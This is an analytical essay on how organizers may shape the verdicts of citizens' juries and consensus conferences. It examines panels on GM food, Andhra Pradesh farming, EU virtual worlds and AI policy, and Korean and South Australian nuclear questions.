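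The environmental groups withdrew before the results of the exercise came out, partly because of the time it took to comment on long expert reports. Wolfgang van den Daele, who coordinated the exercise, acknowledged that it had taken the technology as its starting point. But he replied that the groups could not claim scientific support in public and then refuse to have the evidence judged scientifically. Although his reply is fair about the evidence on risk, it does not explain why the exercise could not compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds.

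The first Danish conference shows that a panel can reject part of a technology even when the organizer has set the topic. In 1987 the Danish parliament accepted the panel's recommendation and excluded animals from the national research programme on gene technology. According to Levidow, the Danes had greater influence partly because the Board timed the conference to coincide with a parliamentary debate, campaign groups had public money to publicize their arguments, and people discussed biotechnology at more than 500 local meetings over the next three years.

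Goven's and Levidow's argument is difficult to test with these conferences alone. A panel that never questions an assumption may have had no opportunity to do so, or may agree with it. To find out which, researchers would have to give a similar panel a wider question and see whether its verdict changed.

### Four conferences in 1999

Lay panels in Switzerland, Denmark, Canada and Australia all considered GM food within a few months of each other in 1999. Marris and Joly report that the organizers of the first Swiss conference, held in 1998, chose electricity as its topic because they thought GM organisms were too sensitive. They took up GM food in June 1999, at a four-day event in Bern that they called a PubliForum to avoid the word "consensus".

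*The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* (2001) rates the Swiss electricity conference a success and the French conference a failure. It concludes that how democratic a consensus conference is depends heavily on how the organizers frame the issue at the start. This supports Levidow's argument, but the two panels considered different subjects, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the framing.

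The other three conferences took place in March 1999. Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck (2001) compared them in *Publics at the technology table* and concluded that the Danish model "travels well", meaning that it works in different countries and political cultures. This conclusion is about the format, which organizers could follow equally well in all three countries and still lead their panels to the same verdict or to different ones.

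According to Levidow, the Danish panel of 1999 went beyond product safety, asking for measures to stop monopolistic companies from controlling GM products and for an assessment of the ethical questions. Goven lists the three-country comparison among the studies that found public concern about commercial power over biotechnology. All three panels met in the same month, so differences in timing cannot have produced their verdicts. The panels shared a concern that governments and companies had little wish to promote, which suggests that it came from the members themselves or from the wider public debate rather than from the organizers.

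### British panels with other organizers

Britain comes closest to providing a test of Goven's and Levidow's argument, because different bodies there asked panels different questions about GM food. In 1998 a group with mainly academic funding ran a panel called Citizen Foresight. Its organizers wanted members to develop their own expertise, for example by analysing how a technology might shape their lives, instead of only questioning specialists. They asked the panel to evaluate biotechnology in farming, and the panel decided to compare it with other kinds of agriculture. It concluded that Britain did not need GM crops and would not benefit from them, especially given the alternatives.

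Goven and Levidow would expect this result. The 1994 panel considered how to manage GM crops and gave them qualified approval, while the 1998 panel considered whether Britain needed them and said no. But between the two panels, the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, had damaged public trust in official assurances about food, and GM food had become controversial. The organizers' sympathies and the way they ran the panel may also have affected the verdicts.

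The French panel met in the same year as Citizen Foresight and gave a "yes but" to a narrower question. Comparing these two panels removes the difference in date but adds a difference in country. The question, the organizer and the witnesses differ in both comparisons, so any of them could plausibly have caused the different verdicts.

Two British bodies held citizens' juries on GM food in 2003 and got different verdicts, so neither the date nor the country explains the difference. The Food Standards Agency, the government body responsible for food safety, asked its jury whether GM food should be available to buy in Britain, and a majority said yes. The Policy, Ethics and Life Sciences group (PEALS) at Newcastle University ran juries that called for a halt to the sale of GM food and to plans for growing GM crops commercially.

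These verdicts are the strongest sign in the British record that the choice of organizer matters, but they are less contradictory than they look. Jurors with the same opinions could have given both answers, because a juror can dislike GM crops and still think that shops should be free to sell clearly labelled GM food. A question about availability is about consumer choice, while a question about commercial growing is about a decision made on behalf of everyone, including neighbouring farmers. Each body also recruited its own jurors and found its own witnesses, so the verdicts alone are not enough to tell which of these choices mattered.

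The government's own exercise that summer, *GM Nation?*, shows another way organizers can shape what people learn. More than 20,000 people came to its public meetings, and most who spoke were critical or sceptical of the technology. Supporters complained that activists had hijacked the meetings. The organizers also held closed discussion groups, where they screened out people already active on the issue and gave participants a workbook with arguments from both sides.

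The workbook did not say who had made each argument. The exercise's official evaluators later questioned how meaningful information is without its source. Readers who don't know whether a claim comes from a seed company or a conservation group can't allow for the source's interests. But removing the names should also weaken the pull of shared values that appeared in the nanotechnology experiments with invented experts.

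### Rival explanations

Recruitment seems to explain little of the difference between verdicts, although the French organizers took great care over it. The British organizers of 1994 chose among volunteers and the French used a marketing agency, yet both panels gave qualified approval and asked for labelling and better regulation. Neither sample was representative, though, so both may have left out the people most hostile to consensus conferences.

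National politics and timing explain much of the detail in the reports. The French panel's demands covered the main questions of the French debate of 1996 and 1997 but not patents, which had hardly come up in that debate. Panel members absorb these influences from newspapers and conversation as well as from witnesses, so some of the similarity between a panel's report and its briefing would exist whoever wrote the briefing.

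Timing explains less of the panels' general verdict. The British panel met when few people had heard of GM crops and the French panel met during a national dispute over them, yet both gave qualified approval. If opinions on unfamiliar technologies are as easy to change as some survey experiments suggest, the British panel should have been easier to influence, and its organizers' sponsor plainly wanted public support for biotechnology. But the panel disagreed with government policy on patents.

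A science museum ran the British panel with research council money, a parliamentary office ran the French panel, and a state board with long experience of the format ran the Danish panel of 1999. All three panels asked for conditions that went beyond what industry wanted, which is evidence against the verdict depending strongly on the organizer. If organizers could produce the verdicts they preferred, a museum that hoped to improve public understanding of biotechnology would probably not have ended up with a report that campaigners could quote.

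Agreement on conditional approval is only modest evidence that organizers have little influence, however, because panels give that verdict so often. Suppose that nine panels in ten would give it if organizers had little influence, and seven in ten if they had a great deal. Three panels in a row would then give it 73 percent of the time in the first case and 34 percent in the second, so three such verdicts roughly double the odds that organizers have little influence. Agreement on specific demands, such as labelling or limits on monopolies, is better evidence because it is less likely to arise by chance.

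Comparing the three conferences also cannot reveal an influence they all shared. Each presented GM technology as the subject and asked members to agree on a joint report. If starting from the technology leads panels towards managing it, all three verdicts would have shifted in the same direction. In this set, only the Citizen Foresight panel and the Newcastle juries refused GM crops or called for a halt. Neither used the Danish format, and the Citizen Foresight panel compared GM crops with other kinds of farming.

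## Panels accused of steering their members

Critics of the GM conferences mostly accused organizers of leading panels towards accepting a technology, but organizers have also been accused of the opposite. In 2001 a jury of poor farmers in southern India rejected an official plan for agriculture, and one of the plan's funders and several development researchers said the exercise was biased. In 2023 and 2024 two European panels gave advice close to official policy on digital technology, and researchers who had watched them said the panels' design had produced this result.

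### A farmers' jury in Andhra Pradesh

In 1999 the government of Andhra Pradesh, an Indian state of more than 70 million people, published a development plan called Vision 2020. The consulting firm McKinsey helped write it, and the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development (DFID) were its main outside funders. Small farmers had almost no say in the plan, which would merge their farms, mechanize agriculture and introduce genetically engineered crops. Under the plan, the share of people living off the land would fall from 70 to 40 percent by 2020.

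In *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge* (2003), Pimbert and Wakeford describe the jury they organized in response. Its name, Prajateerpu, means "people's verdict" in Telugu, the state's main language. Michel Pimbert worked at the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) in London, and Tom Wakeford at the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Sussex. Local groups that wanted to help people the plan had ignored had approached Pimbert in 2000. The Indian partners were the University of Hyderabad, a national biodiversity planning project, and a coalition of 140 non-governmental organizations (NGOs). Dutch government aid paid 65 percent of the cost and the Rockefeller Foundation 30 percent. The organizers did not claim to be neutral about power, and said they wanted to help poor farmers influence policy.

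Researchers from the university asked community workers to suggest farmers as jurors, then interviewed the farmers at home. They wanted people near or below the poverty line who had no close connection to NGOs or political parties and were likely to speak up. Ten of the 19 jurors were Dalits, the lowest group in the caste system, and seven came from indigenous communities. Fourteen were women. None farmed more than seven acres. One juror, an office worker from a town, was there to give a consumer's view.

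The jury met at a government farm advice centre from 25 June to 1 July 2001 and watched three half-hour videos. Pimbert and Wakeford describe them in *An introduction to Prajateerpu* as simulated news reports, each showing one possible future. The first showed Vision 2020. The second showed organic farming for export, drawing on proposals from an international organic farming federation and a trade body linked to the United Nations. The third showed local self-reliance, with long-distance trade only in surpluses and in goods that people could not produce locally. Two members of the oversight panel checked the scripts for fairness before filming.

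Each witness then argued for one of the futures and answered questions for about as long. Jurors could choose one future, combine parts of all three or write their own. Pimbert and Wakeford list 13 witnesses, including the state's deputy director of agriculture, a government adviser on biotechnology and a representative of the seed company Syngenta. Another was a professor who coordinated a group within the biodiversity project, which was one of the organizing partners.

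The oversight panel had five members. A retired Supreme Court judge chaired it, and the others came from the Dutch embassy, the charity ActionAid India, an indigenous people's organization and an ecological farming group. The organizers invited DFID, the World Bank and an Indian tobacco company to take part in the oversight, but none accepted. DFID, the World Bank and the UN-linked trade body did not send witnesses either.

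Pimbert and Wakeford consider this panel diverse enough, but its members were fairly close to the project. The Dutch government was the main funder. The recruiters had looked for jurors through bodies including the aid agency, the indigenous organization and the farming group. ActionAid also supplied one of the three facilitators. This does not mean that the panel was lenient, but none of its members spoke for the supporters of Vision 2020.

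The jury opposed the planned fall in the number of people living off the land, the merging of farms, contract farming, machinery that replaces workers, and GM crops, including insect-resistant cotton and rice with added vitamin A. It wanted self-reliance, community control over resources, and farming that built on local knowledge. Wakeford and Singh report in *The people's vision* that the jurors concluded GM crops would do little to reduce malnutrition.

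### The argument over the Prajateerpu report

The organizers launched their report at the UK parliament in March 2002 and paid for a juror, Anjamma, to travel from her village to present the verdict. Newspapers covered it, and members of parliament asked the development minister about British aid to the state. In a second article, *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge*, Wakeford and Pimbert (2004) write that the head of DFID in India then complained to both British institutes. DFID said the report contained "gross misinformation" and misrepresented its work.

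IDS, which received 60 to 70 percent of its budget from DFID, removed the report from its bookshop. IIED, which received about 18 percent, kept it on its website. Both institutes attached a disclaimer to the report for a time, and IDS did not restore open access until December 2003. Wakeford and Pimbert were parties to this dispute, so their account gives one side.

In August and September 2002 the two institutes held an online forum about the affair. *Contributions on issues of representation in citizen juries and similar participatory approaches* (Stirling, Gaventa and colleagues, 2003) contains part of the debate, and the moderators summarized it in Scoones and Thompson's *Participatory processes for policy change* (2003).

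Keith Bezanson and Nigel Cross, the directors of IDS and IIED, objected to the choice of jurors. They expected local NGOs to oppose the modernization of farming on principle, so asking those NGOs to suggest jurors may have favoured one verdict. They considered this legitimate as long as the report declared the bias, but thought it had not. John Gaventa, a professor at IDS, replied that the report explained over several pages how the researchers had chosen the jurors. Both could be right, since a report can explain its selection method without stating that the method makes one verdict more likely.

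Francisco Sagasti, who ran a development project in Peru, pointed out that articulate farmers have usually dealt with NGOs or political parties, so the selection criteria conflicted. The organizers' own account supports him. They reported that all the participants had some involvement with a community group, which they saw as an advantage because such people could carry on campaigning afterwards.

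The videos drew similar objections. According to Scoones and Thompson, Bezanson and Cross saw the scenarios as a self-fulfilling prophecy because they left the jurors only one possible choice. Sagasti thought scenarios should be equally appealing. L. David Brown of Harvard University answered that small farmers were never likely to favour a future that threatened their land, and that a "balanced" video that hid this threat could also have distorted the verdict.

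Some people involved in the jury also found fault with the videos. A witness from the organic farming federation said the second one wrongly implied that supermarkets would dominate organic exports. Y. D. Naidu, a member of the oversight panel, called the videos "a bit of a caricature at times but it works!", meaning that the exaggeration helped jurors see the larger picture. His acceptance of a caricature makes it unclear how strictly the panel checked the scripts.

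Brown's reply is convincing on the main point, because the government's own plan forecast that far fewer people would live off the land. It is less convincing on what would happen to those who left. Priya Deshingkar and Craig Johnson had spent a year doing fieldwork in the state for a DFID-funded project. They reported that many poor people farmed only because they had no other choice, and more paid work outside agriculture might help them more. Scoones and Thompson thought that a scenario based on this research could have complemented the other three. The jurors were free to propose such a future themselves, but without a video or a witness to explain it.

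The organizers admit that the missing witnesses may have weakened the case for some of the futures. But they say they invited the absent organizations repeatedly over several months, and they suspect that some were unwilling to come. If so, attendance may have affected the verdict without any misconduct by the organizers. If absences alone counted as proof of steering, a powerful organization could discredit any panel by refusing to send a witness.

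Gaventa asked whether anyone would have worried about the evidence if the jury had endorsed the plan. Biksham Gujja of the conservation group WWF argued that people should raise such objections before a panel meets, not after its verdict. These are fair points about the critics' motives, but they do not answer the criticisms. Likewise, the jury's defenders might have worried more about its recruitment if a seed company's contacts had suggested the farmers and the farmers had then approved GM crops.

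Some of the distortion may have happened after the hearings. Deshingkar and Johnson say the jurors raised debt, corruption and the need for market access, and that the press and NGOs left these out in favour of their own concerns. Scoones and Thompson think the demand for a verdict also discouraged the jury from exploring the trade-offs between the scenarios. Time was short, and the facilitators encouraged recommendations that most jurors could accept.

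### The European panel on virtual worlds

The European Commission, the EU's executive, ran a citizens' panel on virtual worlds (computer-generated environments that people enter, often with a headset) over three weekends from February to April 2023. Recruiters contacted people at random, mostly by telephone, and about 4.5 percent agreed to take part. According to the Commission's final report, *European Citizens’ Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023), 140 people from all 27 member states attended at least one weekend and 127 attended the last.

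The steering committee consisted of Commission officials and contractors, who included Missions Publiques, a French consultancy, and the foundation that succeeded the Danish Board of Technology. One of the two Commission departments on the committee was preparing the policy that the panel would advise on. The steering committee chose five outside experts for a Knowledge Committee, which also had one Commission official. The Knowledge Committee drafted the briefing booklet and, according to the Commission, made sure that the panel heard a balanced range of views.

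Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart, researchers in Brussels, attended every weekend of this panel and of a Belgian panel on AI the following year. They took notes, spoke to organizers and participants, and studied the materials and recommendations. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), they argue that both panels served to build support for existing policies that suit large technology companies. By "citizenwashing" they mean giving the impression that an institution acts on citizens' views when it has not seriously considered them.

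Petit and Oleart's first complaint is that the panel's question assumed that the EU should help to develop virtual worlds. The Commission asked what should "guide the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". Levidow made the same objection to public exercises on GM crops. Petit and Oleart also report that Missions Publiques had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose the topic.

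Critics of the European Commission's booklet *European Citizens Panel virtual worlds* (2023) object that it gives online clothes shopping as the first benefit of virtual worlds and puts medicine and education later. The booklet does present them in that order. It also forecasts a market worth almost €900 billion by 2030 and says that the EU "needs to steer the development" of the technology. But its section on pitfalls covers addiction, election manipulation, the abuse of children and the risk that a few large companies will control access.

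Petit and Oleart say the panel largely obscured the role of the companies behind virtual worlds. That may describe the talks they heard, but the booklet says plainly that large technology firms have a direct economic interest in the technology. They are right that some subjects got little attention. The booklet's pitfalls omit energy use, mining and supply chains, although the Commission says speakers discussed environmental effects.

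Petit and Oleart found that Commission staff provided most of the expert input, followed by academics and then by companies and consultants. Their main example is a manager from the car maker Renault, whose talk came with a three-minute promotional video about the company's use of virtual worlds, and the organizers presented no opposing view. The Commission's list of speakers partly supports this account. Not counting the opening and closing remarks and the Knowledge Committee, it names eight Commission officials and eight outsiders. Three of the outsiders came from companies, but the others included a citizens' rights organization and a consortium of investigative journalists.

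The timetable may have mattered more than the list of speakers. On the second day, participants made collages of the best and worst virtual worlds they could imagine in 2050. Petit and Oleart say that participants did not yet know enough to connect these visions to reality, but that the recommendations were based on them. On the third day, the Knowledge Committee answered participants' questions in a short session shared with a comedy troupe, which improvised joke answers to the same questions. During the final weekend, one participant still asked what the metaverse was.

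The Commission's report gives a more favourable account, in which participants sent in more than 150 written questions and experts answered 30 of them in writing between the first two weekends and dealt with the rest in person. The answers may still have come too late. If people interpret new facts to fit their first clear opinion, as Druckman and Bolsen found, answers that arrived after the collages would have had less effect.

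Petit and Oleart call the speakers' influence on the panel's 23 recommendations "clear". They point out that more than a quarter concerned research, innovation and the labour market, while only one mentioned penalties for companies and only one mentioned binding legislation.

Petit and Oleart's count of the panel's recommendations on legislation seems too low. In the first recommendation of *Developing fair and desirable European Virtual Worlds* (2023), the European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds asks governments to adjust and harmonize labour law where necessary. *Virtual worlds for everyone*, an article on a German website about citizens' assemblies, describes another recommendation for an EU regulation on when users must reveal their identity. Agence Europe's *Virtual worlds, a random sample of citizens recommends regular reviews* (2023) reports that the panel also wanted certification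 for companies. Petit and Oleart may have counted only recommendations that explicitly called for binding rules on companies, but the panel still wanted more regulation than their figure suggests.

In July 2023 the European Commission published its strategy on virtual worlds with an accompanying staff document, *Citizens' panel report on virtual worlds*, which reproduces all 23 of the panel's recommendations. *Virtual worlds for everyone* says that the recommendations largely inspired the strategy. Petit and Oleart say that the strategy mostly kept them separate and cited them where they supported its arguments. If the Commission did adopt the panel's ideas, some of the agreement between the two would come from the panel's influence on the policy.

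### The Belgian panel on artificial intelligence

The Belgian foreign ministry brought together 60 Belgians for three weekends between February and April 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU. Missions Publiques again helped run the panel. The ministry asked the panel how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, about two months before the panel first met.

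The organizers did not provide a briefing booklet, because they wanted to hear what people thought and felt about AI before telling them anything. According to Petit and Oleart, participants instead received a list of books, films and television series, including books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division, the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the dystopian series *Black Mirror*. Participants also saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI. Organizers who give no briefing therefore still affect what people learn first, and in this case much of it came from technology companies and science fiction.

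More than 40 experts spoke, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Petit and Oleart say that critics from trade unions and digital rights groups were missing, and that nobody discussed the low-paid workers abroad whose labour AI systems rely on. They also saw a moderator cut off a participant who had noted that a talk on military AI mentioned Ukraine often but not Israel. The expert later briefly acknowledged Israel's use of AI in war. Petit and Oleart could follow only the French-speaking working groups, but they attended the plenary sessions and found similar arguments in the Dutch-speaking groups.

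Petit and Oleart's most serious charge is that the organizers changed the speakers for the last weekend because participants had been so critical of AI in the earlier sessions. The organizers said they wanted to "re-balance" this negative view. Petit and Oleart add that none of the earlier experts had attacked AI outright. But if those experts were mostly positive and participants were critical anyway, the choice of speakers did not determine what participants thought in those sessions.

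The panel produced nine messages, each with a vision for the future. Participants mentioned the risks of AI 14 times in these texts, but the visions stressed European leadership, private investment, low taxes and partnerships between government and business. Petit and Oleart quote the organizers' report, which called the result a message to society and "not just political players". They take this as a sign that the organizers never meant the panel to affect policy, but it could equally mean that the organizers also wanted a wider audience.

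### Which choice changed which recommendation

A charge of steering is easier to test if critics specify which of the organizers' choices changed which part of the verdict. The table lists the main links that critics of the three panels have suggested, with another possible cause for each change.

| Panel | Choice that critics blame | Effect on the verdict | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
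| Andhra Pradesh | Community and NGO contacts suggested jurors | Opposition to modern farming and distant markets | Small farmers would lose most from the plan |
| Andhra Pradesh | Three video scenarios | Rejection of Vision 2020 | The plan itself forecast fewer people on the land |
| Virtual worlds | Question assumed development would go ahead | No challenge to the technology itself | Members may not have wanted to stop it |
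| Virtual worlds | Many officials and some companies among the speakers | Stress on innovation, few penalties | Members may have cared most about jobs and training |
| Belgium | Organizers stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" | Visions of Europe as a leader in AI | Members may have held this view already |
| Belgium | New speakers for the last weekend | None specified | |

None of the three exercises had a comparison panel that heard different evidence or answered a different question. The closest comparison in Andhra Pradesh was Deshingkar and Johnson's fieldwork, which suggested that many poor people would rather leave farming. But the fieldwork involved different people and a different method from the jury, so the contrast does not show whether the jurors' recruitment, the videos or the discussion produced the verdict.

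Critics of Prajateerpu objected to both the choice of jurors and the videos. Adding a fourth video, about jobs outside farming, for another jury recruited by the same researchers would test the choice of scenarios. Showing the original videos to a jury of farmers drawn by lot would test the recruitment. Without these comparisons, recruitment is the more plausible explanation for the verdict, because poor farmers had an obvious reason to reject the plan before they saw any video.

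The link between the Commission's question and its panel's recommendations is the easiest to accept, because a panel that must say how to develop virtual worlds is unlikely to advise against developing them. But the members may have agreed with the question's assumption, as the GM panels may have done. Petit and Oleart describe people who wanted to look beyond their own experience of the technology but lacked the information to do so, and they describe nobody who challenged the assumption.

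Only one of the two European panels received a booklet, yet Petit and Oleart found much the same emphasis on innovation and competitiveness in both. This suggests that the booklet was not the main cause, but the evidence is weak because the panels also had different topics and members. They shared a contractor, a European focus and a liking for demonstrations of the technology, any of which could have led both in the same direction. Both panels may also simply have reflected what many Europeans think.

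### What agreement with the organizer proves

In all three cases, the verdict resembled what critics took to be the organizers' own view. How strongly this suggests steering depends on how likely an unsteered panel would have been to agree with its organizers. Suppose a steered panel agrees with its organizers 19 times in 20. Agreement then nearly doubles the odds that steering took place if an unsteered panel would agree half the time, but raises them by only about 6 percent if an unsteered panel would agree nine times in ten.

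Prajateerpu would probably have reached a similar verdict whoever organized it, since most groups of very poor farmers would dislike a plan that expected a large share of them to leave the land. The European panels are harder to judge. Requests for training, research and fair rules are common and would probably have appeared anyway, but 60 ordinary Belgians seem less likely to ask for lower taxes on AI companies without prompting. No survey of similar people shows how many wanted these measures before the panel met.

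An organizer and a panel can also agree because the organizer recruited people who already shared its view, as critics suspected in Andhra Pradesh, or because it adopted the panel's view afterwards, as defenders of the virtual worlds panel claim. Selective recruitment makes a panel a poor guide to what the wider public thinks, but it doesn't mean anyone misled the members. Pimbert and Wakeford say they deliberately favoured the poor and did not seek to represent all social groups.

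Petit and Oleart accept that agreement between a panel and public policy is not a problem in itself, but say it becomes suspicious when companies affected by the policy have lobbied heavily to shape it. Such lobbying is a good reason to distrust the policy, but it is not evidence that the panel's members would have reached another view with different speakers, because people can come to support a policy for reasons unrelated to its origins.

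A panel's disagreement with its organizer is usually better evidence about steering than its agreement. If steered panels agree with their organizers 95% of the time, a disagreement cuts the odds of steering to a tenth of their previous value when unsteered panels agree half the time, and to half when they agree 90% of the time. The Prajateerpu jurors were interested in better access to markets, which does not fit easily with the local self-reliance that many of the jury's supporters favoured. One juror had a surplus at home that he could not sell, and he asked the Syngenta representative why this was so if food was so scarce. The jurors probably brought this concern with them. The European panel's call for changes to labour law is weaker evidence against steering, because the Commission had not said that it opposed such changes.

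The Belgian organizers' decision to change the speakers differs from the evidence in the other two disputes because it concerns what the organizers intended. If Petit and Oleart's account is right, the organizers judged the participants' opinions too negative and chose new speakers to counter them. That fits the definition of undue influence better than anything in the other disputes. An organizer could defend the change as a way to restore balance, but only by showing that the earlier speakers had been one-sided against AI, and Petit and Oleart say they mostly favoured it. Nobody can tell whether the new speakers changed the nine messages without a comparison panel.

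## Methods for limiting organizers' influence and how they have worked

Organizers can delegate some of their choices, or let outsiders inspect those choices before or after a panel meets. Governments and researchers have tried both methods, sometimes on contentious subjects such as nuclear power, and the complaints that followed show each method's weaknesses.

### Oversight panels with opposing members

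When an oversight panel includes both sides of a dispute, each side has reason to object to anything in the question, the materials or the witness list that favours the other, so what remains should be acceptable to both. Roberts and Lightbody (2017) reviewed ten citizens' juries and similar events on energy and the environment in *Experts and evidence in public decision making*. In most of them, the oversight panel decided which themes or points of view the witnesses should cover, and in several it also suggested witnesses.

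| Event | Length | Members | Witnesses | Who chose the witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracking, Lancashire, 2016 | 5 evenings | 15 | 5 | Oversight panel |
| Electricity, New Brunswick, 2015 | 2.5 days | 12 | 7 | Organizers |
| Ban on some GM crops, Oregon, 2014 | 4 days | 20 | 5 | Official campaign supplied supporters; organizers found opponents |
| Energy, New South Wales, 2012 | 4 days | 54 at each of two sites | 6 to 9 | Organizers for the first day, jurors for the second |
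| Nuclear waste, South Australia, first jury, 2016 | 4 days | 50 | 23 | Jurors, from 85 names |
| Nuclear waste, South Australia, second jury, 2016 | 5.5 days | 350 | 31 | Jurors, from 200 names |

The most common number of witnesses was five, which was also the minimum. When there are so few witnesses, an oversight panel that leaves out one point of view removes a large part of the evidence.

Supporters and opponents on an oversight panel can agree to leave out witnesses, as they did on the Scottish wind farm panel, which decided not to hear from anyone who lived near a wind farm. An oversight panel is also unlikely to notice an assumption that all its members share, which was Goven's complaint about pairing supporters with opponents on GM crops. Some panels don't represent both sides. Prajateerpu's had nobody who spoke for the government's plan, partly because the plan's backers turned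 down their invitations.

### Opposing sides write the briefing

An organizer can let each side write its own briefing material instead of approving one neutral text. South Korea did this in 2017, when the government set up a commission to find out whether informed citizens wanted to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in wanted to move the country away from nuclear power, but construction of the reactors was already 28.8 percent complete (IDE-JETRO, 2018).

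A lawyer chaired the commission, and its eight other members had backgrounds in the social sciences, science and technology, statistics and conflict management. FoE Japan (2018), an environmental group that opposes nuclear power, reports that no expert from either camp sat on it. Both camps instead joined a separate council that negotiated the materials.

The most detailed record is a day-by-day chronology, *신고리 5,6호기 건설 중단부터 건설 재개 결정까지* ("From the halt in construction of Shin-Kori 5 and 6 to the decision to resume", 2017). It is written from the side of those who wanted to resume. The commission's pollsters interviewed 20,006 people by telephone, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part. The commission drew 500 of these at random, matching the wider survey's proportions by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. Participants studied a booklet and six online lectures, then met for three days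 in October. The two camps took turns speaking first in each session.

According to Participedia, the booklet had 70 pages. Each camp wrote one chapter, and experts checked the claims. The two chapters appeared in reverse order in a random half of the copies, which spread any advantage of coming first equally between the camps.

The two sides first disagreed over the table of contents for the briefing materials. Supporters of construction proposed five questions, beginning with whether nuclear power was economical and whether it was safe. Opponents wanted to begin with energy policy in Korea and abroad and to cover disputes over how the reactors were approved. The commission drew up its own list of topics.

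Each camp then checked the other's draft. On 8 September they agreed that the commission would decide on neutral headings, and that neither camp would rewrite a chapter the other had already seen. Two days later, according to the chronology, the opponents submitted a chapter after changing more than 40 percent of it. The commission refused to use it. The opponents replied that the headings reflected the other camp's position and that the commission was stopping them from correcting their own text. On 13 September, three days before the panel's first meeting, they rejected the whole timetable.

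The next day the commission accepted two of their four demands, proposed revised headings in answer to the third and postponed the fourth. Supporters of construction refused to accept the new chapter for another week. Either camp could get concessions by threatening to leave, because a panel that heard only one side would have had little authority. Letting opposing camps write the briefing therefore gives some of the organizer's power to whichever side is more willing to leave.

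Fact-checking the booklet caused as much trouble. The Korean Nuclear Society, part of the pro-construction camp, said it had raised 19 objections to the opponents' text. The commission adopted two, dealt with five in footnotes and let 12 of the disputed statements stand. One objection concerned the claim that the world had built 417 gigawatts of wind power, 229 of solar and only 27 of nuclear between 2000 and 2015. The society put new nuclear capacity at 54 gigawatts and said the lower figure left out reactors waiting for maintenance or permits. Wind and solar are far ahead on either figure, but a gigawatt of nuclear capacity usually produces much more electricity in a year than a gigawatt of wind or solar, so the comparison could mislead readers whichever number the booklet printed.

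Five days before the final weekend, the Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained that the opponents' last video lecture had overstated a payment to the American company Bechtel a hundredfold. Participants could ask both sides about such claims, but by then they had little time to check the answers.

The camps also argued about who could speak. At the opponents' request, the commission asked the government on 20 September to stop the state-owned reactor operator and state research institutes from helping the supporters. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) protested that the government could still promote its own policy of phasing out nuclear power. On 2 October the commission ruled that scientists from the state institutes could take part, because no law prevented it and participants needed their knowledge.

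Before the final weekend, the commission decided that it would follow the majority if the gap exceeded the margin of error, which gave it less room to interpret the result. Of the 471 people who completed the final survey, 59.5 percent wanted to resume construction and 40.5 percent wanted to stop. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) gives the first figure as 59.2, probably by mistake, since the two would then total less than 100. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the commission also recommended gradually reducing the share of nuclear power. The government accepted the verdict and resumed construction.

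The president had wanted to stop the reactors, so the verdict is good evidence that his government did not control the panel. The verdict also suggests that the dispute over the booklet did not decide the outcome, because the camp that had to give way on the opponents' chapter won by 19 points. A different booklet might still have changed the result, since everyone read the same two chapters and a weak case by either camp would have affected all 471 people.

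In 2012 the Japanese government held a similar event on how much nuclear power the country should use in 2030. Support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly, according to Matsui (2020), who compares the two events. The Japanese participants had lived through the Fukushima accident the year before, and they considered a long-term goal, while the Koreans considered two partly built reactors. The Korean participants could back the reactors and still want less nuclear power in future, which a single question about nuclear power would not have shown.

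### Jurors choose the witnesses

Letting jurors pick the witnesses takes from organizers the choice that critics complain about most. South Australia tried it in 2016, after a royal commission recommended that the state build a facility for other countries' nuclear waste. A first jury of about 50 people identified issues for the public to discuss, and a second considered under what circumstances, if any, the state could take the waste. The newDemocracy Foundation designed the process and the company democracyCo ran it. *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, by Carson, who was the foundation's research director, gives the second jury 328 members, though newspapers reported 350.

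*Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury* (Manning, 2016) describes how one jury chose its witnesses. Twelve organizations proposed 160 people, and jurors took home short biographies of them after the first day. Late on the second day, the jurors added 40 names without biographies. Each juror then received five red stickers to place beside the names they wanted. Haydon Manning, a political scientist who testified to the jury and wanted the state to investigate the plan further, heard that some jurors had put all five stickers on one name. He suspected that opponents of the plan had organized these votes.

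A small group could have had a large effect under these rules. If 328 jurors each place five stickers, 200 names receive an average of about eight each. Carson estimates that about 5 percent of jurors held strong views, or 16 people with 80 stickers. If they all backed the same four names, each name would get 20 stickers from them alone, while jurors who had not agreed on names beforehand would scatter theirs. No count of the stickers shows whether this happened, but an organizer could prevent it by letting jurors give each name only one sticker and by dividing the list into subjects.

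None of the witnesses jurors voted for could explain the royal commission's financial model, so democracyCo added three more. Its chief executive, Emma Lawson, said in InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016) that jurors had written down questions about the model, regulation and the effects of radiation on health, but had not picked anyone to answer them. Some jurors thought the company wanted more witnesses who supported the plan. Brett Aylen, an architect on the jury, said he felt "a little bit manipulated" and would have minded less if the company had said beforehand that it might add witnesses. Another juror was comfortable with the additions but thought the process slightly favoured the plan.

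Manning complained of the opposite bias. By his count, the economist who had chaired the commission's advisory committee on modelling got 12 minutes, while economists who opposed the plan got more than 100 over the day. He also said only two of the twelve organizations that proposed witnesses supported the plan, while five opposed it. Business SA, one of the two supporters, agreed that the process overrepresented anti-nuclear views but thought democracyCo had behaved neutrally.

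Two thirds of the jurors rejected the plan under any circumstances, although a comment article from the broadcaster SBS said the process had seemed weighted towards conditional approval. If the organizers were trying to steer the jury towards the plan, they failed. But the verdict may still have depended on the witnesses, because Manning's figures suggest that the jurors mostly heard one side on the economics.

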